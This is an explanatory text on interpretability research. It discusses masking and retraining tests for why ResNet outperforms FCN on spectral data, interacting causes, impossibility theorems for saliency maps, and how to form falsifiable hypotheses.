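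With 60 test spectra, the rise from 83% to 90% would be only four more correct answers, so the estimate would be rough. Repeating the masking test on all ten trained copies of each network would help, because each copy gives a before-and-after comparison with the same weights. Masking other stretches of the same width would show whether the effect is specific to the bump. If the two networks' accuracies differ by only one percentage point, a small error in $G'$ can change the share from 0% to 100%.

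### Masking, retraining and removing shortcuts

Masking the bump in the test spectra isolates how the trained networks use it, because the networks themselves stay the same. But this test can miss harm the bump caused during training. If FCN learned to rely on the bump instead of a more useful peak, it still won't use that peak when the bump is masked, and its accuracy may not rise.

Retraining both networks without the bump lets them learn other features, and measures how much of the accuracy gap depends on the bump being present in both training and testing. If masking left FCN at 83% but retraining raised it to 95%, the bump probably lowered FCN's accuracy by affecting what it learned during training. But FCN might have improved just because a simpler curve is harder to overfit with 60 training spectra. Replacing an equally wide stretch elsewhere and retraining would check for that.

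Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe the same distinction for single units inside a network. Many researchers had switched off units that respond mainly to one class and measured the drop in accuracy. But the network had trained with those units present, so the drop doesn't show that it needed to develop them. In earlier work, Leavitt and Morcos had instead discouraged such units from forming during training. They found that networks mostly didn't need them, and that having fewer could improve accuracy.

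Removing ResNet's residual connections and retraining isolates the effect of the connections themselves, by whatever route they act. If accuracy fell from 97% to 87%, the connections would explain 10 of the 14 points, or 71%. To find out whether they act by helping ResNet ignore the bump, researchers can combine the two interventions, as in these invented accuracies:

| | Bump present | Bump masked |
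|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 97 | 97 |
| ResNet without residual connections | 87 | 95 |

Removing the connections lowers accuracy by 10 points when the bump is present but only 2 when it is masked. So 8 of the 10 points depend on the bump, which would be good evidence for the original explanation.

### When several causes interact

In these invented results, masking the bump explains 50% of the gap and the residual connections explain 71%. The shares add up to 121% because the connections work partly by stopping the bump from misleading the network, and both shares include that effect.

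The causes' shares can also add up to less than the whole gap. Suppose a narrow window and unstable training are each enough to keep FCN's accuracy at 83%. Correcting only one would leave the gap at 14 points, so its share would be zero, but correcting both could close the gap. Researchers who tested one cause at a time would wrongly reject both.

*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) gives a real example of interacting causes. It compares two image encoders, CLIP and DINO, each connected to a language model that answers questions about images. With the language model Qwen2-7B, accuracy on general questions was 57.9% for CLIP and 54.0% for DINO. With Vicuna-7B, the two were almost equal. Only the encoder differed within each comparison, but the size of the gap also depended on the language model, so no part of the gap can be attributed to the encoder alone.

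### What a map cannot establish

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some widely used saliency maps can be no better than guessing at showing how a network responds to a change in its input. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the values it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the value it assigns to a feature depends only on that feature's function.

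An example with one feature $x$ illustrates the problem. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and compare

$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = \begin{cases} 4x & \text{if } x \le 0.5,\\ 3 - 2x & \text{if } x > 0.5.\end{cases}$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so a complete method gives the feature a value of 1 in both. But slightly increasing the feature from 1 raises $f_A$ and lowers $f_B$. A third function, which equals $x$ above 0.5 and stays at 0.5 below it, behaves exactly like $f_A$ near the input, but its feature gets a value of only 0.5. We therefore can't determine whether two networks respond in the same way to small changes to the input by checking whether their maps match.

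The theorem concerns a user who sees only the map and has to choose between two possible responses, such as rising and falling. In the worst case,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

If the user's rule is guaranteed to detect a falling output 80% of the time, it can't be guaranteed to detect a rising one more than 20% of the time, and guessing "falling" at random 80% of the time and "rising" otherwise could do as well.

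The proof makes two main assumptions. The feature must be able to vary around the input, with part of the baseline outside the range of interest. The possible networks must also be flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size can. Linear models lack this flexibility, and most of these methods work correctly on them.

The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM or occlusion, and the input gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. It is also a worst-case result, so real training might produce networks whose maps are more informative. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with ten trained networks for each. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing. On three image datasets, these methods, SHAP and integrated gradients were all close to guessing. But the image tests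 changed one pixel at a time, while most explanations of accuracy gaps concern whole regions.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for much simpler functions, in which features matter as a group. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the problem to gradients. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the classifier could label other inputs. If a function can bend arbitrarily sharply, its gradient at one input does not restrict its labels elsewhere. Gradients become informative if the function is known to be smooth enough. The proofs concern tabular data, but they are consistent with the BlockMNIST experiments, where the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks located the digit.

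Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the question precisely and then query the network directly. They consider whether a change of up to $\delta$ in one feature can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$. If the output changes at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, $n$ random queries detect this with a probability of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries give 92%. For ten pixels that can all change together, reaching 90% takes about 20,000 queries, because there are so many combinations to search. Testing a specific hypothesis takes far fewer. For example, testing whether the average bump improves FCN's accuracy takes one altered copy of each of the 60 test spectra.

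### Maps as a source of hypotheses

A saliency map can supply that specific hypothesis. Researchers might not have thought to check horse photographs for a copyright tag, but the Fisher classifier's maps highlighted one, and editing the photographs confirmed that it mattered. If researchers test what a map suggests, a misleading map leads only to an unnecessary experiment. Günther and colleagues likewise consider uninformative explanations less of a problem in exploratory work than in legal or safety-critical decisions.

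Leavitt and Morcos make a similar case. They regard intuition as an essential starting point, and note that one method can suggest a hypothesis and another test it. But they object that many researchers produce a picture and stop there. They ask for falsifiable claims, and warn that a picture can give people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that a falsifiable claim about a network's failure needs a stable cause to manipulate, predictable effects and clear criteria for success.

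Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a hypothesis step by step, an approach that also works for the Meat spectra. "ResNet is better because it filters out non-distinctive regions" is very weak, because it doesn't specify which regions or what would count against it. "ResNet's maps are blue on the bump" is testable, but could be true even if the bump had no effect on accuracy. "Masking the bump raises FCN's accuracy" is stronger because it predicts the result of an intervention.

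A strong version would also specify the size of the effect, a control and a rival explanation. For example, masking the bump should raise FCN's average accuracy by at least 7 percentage points, change ResNet's by less than 1, and help FCN more than masking any other stretch of the same width. If the width of FCN's window explains the accuracy gap instead, masking should hardly change the gap, but an FCN with a 40-point window should come close to 97% accuracy.
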